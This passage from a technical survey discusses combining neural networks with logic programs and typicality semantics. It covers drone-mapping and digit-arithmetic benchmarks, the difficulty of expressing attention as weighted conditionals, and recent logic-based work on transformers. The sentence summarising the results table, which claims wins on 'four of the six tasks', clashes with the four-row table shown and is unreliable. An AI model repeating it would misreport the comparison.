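The rules helped with the harder direction and slightly hurt the easier one. But the ordinary training never included the reversed relations, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain required a logic program. Adding reversed examples to the training data might have worked just as well.

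Skryagin and colleagues also used their solver to map where drones may fly over Paris, which took 57 minutes. They estimated from a smaller grid that one older system would have needed more than five days and another more than seven. The number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of network outputs that a program has to evaluate together.

The second system replaces the solver with a procedure that can learn. Eiter, Inoue and Moriyama (2026), in *Neural Decision–Propagation for Answer Set Programming*, compute a solution by alternating two steps. A neural network decides which statements to treat as false, and fuzzy rules then derive which others must be true. They proved that if the rule step runs to completion and every final value is 0 or 1, the result is a solution of the program.

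They compared their system with NeurASP and SLASH, which pass a network's outputs to a conventional solver. In each task, a network had to learn to read handwritten digits with only the result of a calculation on those digits as a label. Training stopped after ten epochs or 3,000 seconds.

| Task | Neural decision–propagation | NeurASP | SLASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.2%, 160 s | 97.1%, 1,612 s | 97.8%, 430 s |
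| Sum of two-digit numbers | 96.1%, 235 s | 94.6%, time ran out | 96.5%, 2,374 s |
| Calculations with handwritten operators | 100%, 346 s | 100%, 385 s | 100%, 166 s |
| Membership among five digits | 97.5%, 969 s | 59.7%, time ran out | 60.3%, time ran out |

The new system gave the most accurate answers on four of the six tasks, tied on one and came second on the other. It does not yet support constraints, choice rules or aggregates such as sums, all of which the Italian group's programs use.

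Another of their experiments shows one way to handle a network that contradicts stated rules. A classifier read the digits in 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, and a solver had to complete them. If the solver treats every reading as a fact, one misread digit can make the puzzle unsolvable or lead to a wrong solution, much as the false fact about Anna ruined the knowledge base. Eiter and colleagues' system used the readings only as hints. With a classifier trained on 1% of the data, it completed 74.3% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 70.5% for a solver that treated the readings as facts. With the full training data, the figures were 95.3% and 92.8%. The gains are modest, but they suggest that a network's outputs should be open to revision when the rules are certain, as they are in sudoku. Because a psychologist's rules about emotions are not certain, there is reason to give weights to both the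 rules and the network's outputs.

None of these systems uses typicality inclusions or explains an already trained network. They are more useful than the conditional logic for making a network follow rules, but less useful for checking whether it follows them.

### Names, size and multiplication

Most modern networks lack inputs that people can name. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and psychologists' rules don't refer to individual values. An expert's axiom about lip corners can be combined with such a network only if a unit or an added classifier represents lip corners. If an automatic label for a hidden unit fits only the unit's strongest activations, an axiom that relies on the label may exclude the wrong inputs.

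Size is a second obstacle, but only for proofs, which involve every unit. In 2022 the solver could handle only 17 yes-or-no inputs and 8 hidden units. If the translation applied to language models, one with 7 billion weights would need about 180,000 times as many conditionals as the largest artificial networks in the 2023 tests.

The translation would need few changes for convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small set of weights at every position. Each unit still computes a fixed weighted sum. Many of these networks contain pooling units, which output the highest of several activations. A conditional with "or" on its right-hand side can express this, because the value of an "or" in Gödel logic is the maximum of the values it joins. Unbounded activations would still need rescaling.

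Attention, the central operation of transformers, is harder to translate into weighted conditionals. For each word in a text, an attention layer assigns the other words shares that add up to 1, multiplies each word's values by its share, and adds up the results. The layer computes both the shares and the values from the current text, so it multiplies one activation by another, whereas the weight in a weighted conditional is a constant.

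No single unit with an always-increasing activation function can compute such a product. Suppose a unit had to output x × y. The inputs (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) have the same product, so they must have the same weighted sum, which requires equal weights for x and y. But (0.5, 0.5) also has the product 0.25, and with equal weights its sum differs from theirs unless both weights are 0.

Weighted conditionals can get around this because their right-hand side can be a compound concept. In product logic, "x and y" has the degree x × y, so the conditional "typical zs are both x and y, +1" expresses the multiplication exactly. This approach again loses some KLM postulates. Attention also involves negative values, and its shares come from the softmax function, which the translation does not cover. Bartoli and colleagues leave open whether their encoding of weights extends to other kinds of network.

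### Transformers and language models

Checking statements on data avoids the problem with attention because it needs only a table of activations between 0 and 1. One could already record a named feature's activations in a language model over a collection of texts and test a typicality inclusion about that feature. However, a limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no application of typicality semantics to transformers or language models. The search did not cover convolutional networks, for which the closest known work uses concept induction to label hidden units.

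*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) presents a related idea, using a preferential semantics close to that of Kraus and colleagues to describe prompts. The literal content of a prompt rules out some interpretations, and its implied purpose ranks the rest. A statement follows from the prompt if it holds in all the best-ranked interpretations. This ranking concerns what a prompt means and does not come from a model's activations.

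*Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026) suggests reading attention as a family of conditional rules, in which the match between words determines how far each rule applies. Its conditionals belong to intuitionistic logic, which is stricter than classical logic, and have no typicality operator. The method works only when a prompt exactly matches part of a stored sentence, so it fails if the prompt contains a misspelling. Both this paper and *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction* (2026), published seven months later, call explaining transformers in this way an open challenge.

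*Predicate Neuron* (2026) builds logic into a small transformer by replacing some of its ordinary layers with a layer of fuzzy predicates. After ten epochs, the loss was 3.82, compared with 3.87 for the plain version. The 1.3% improvement shows that such a layer need not harm a small language model, but it does not explain what either version has learned.
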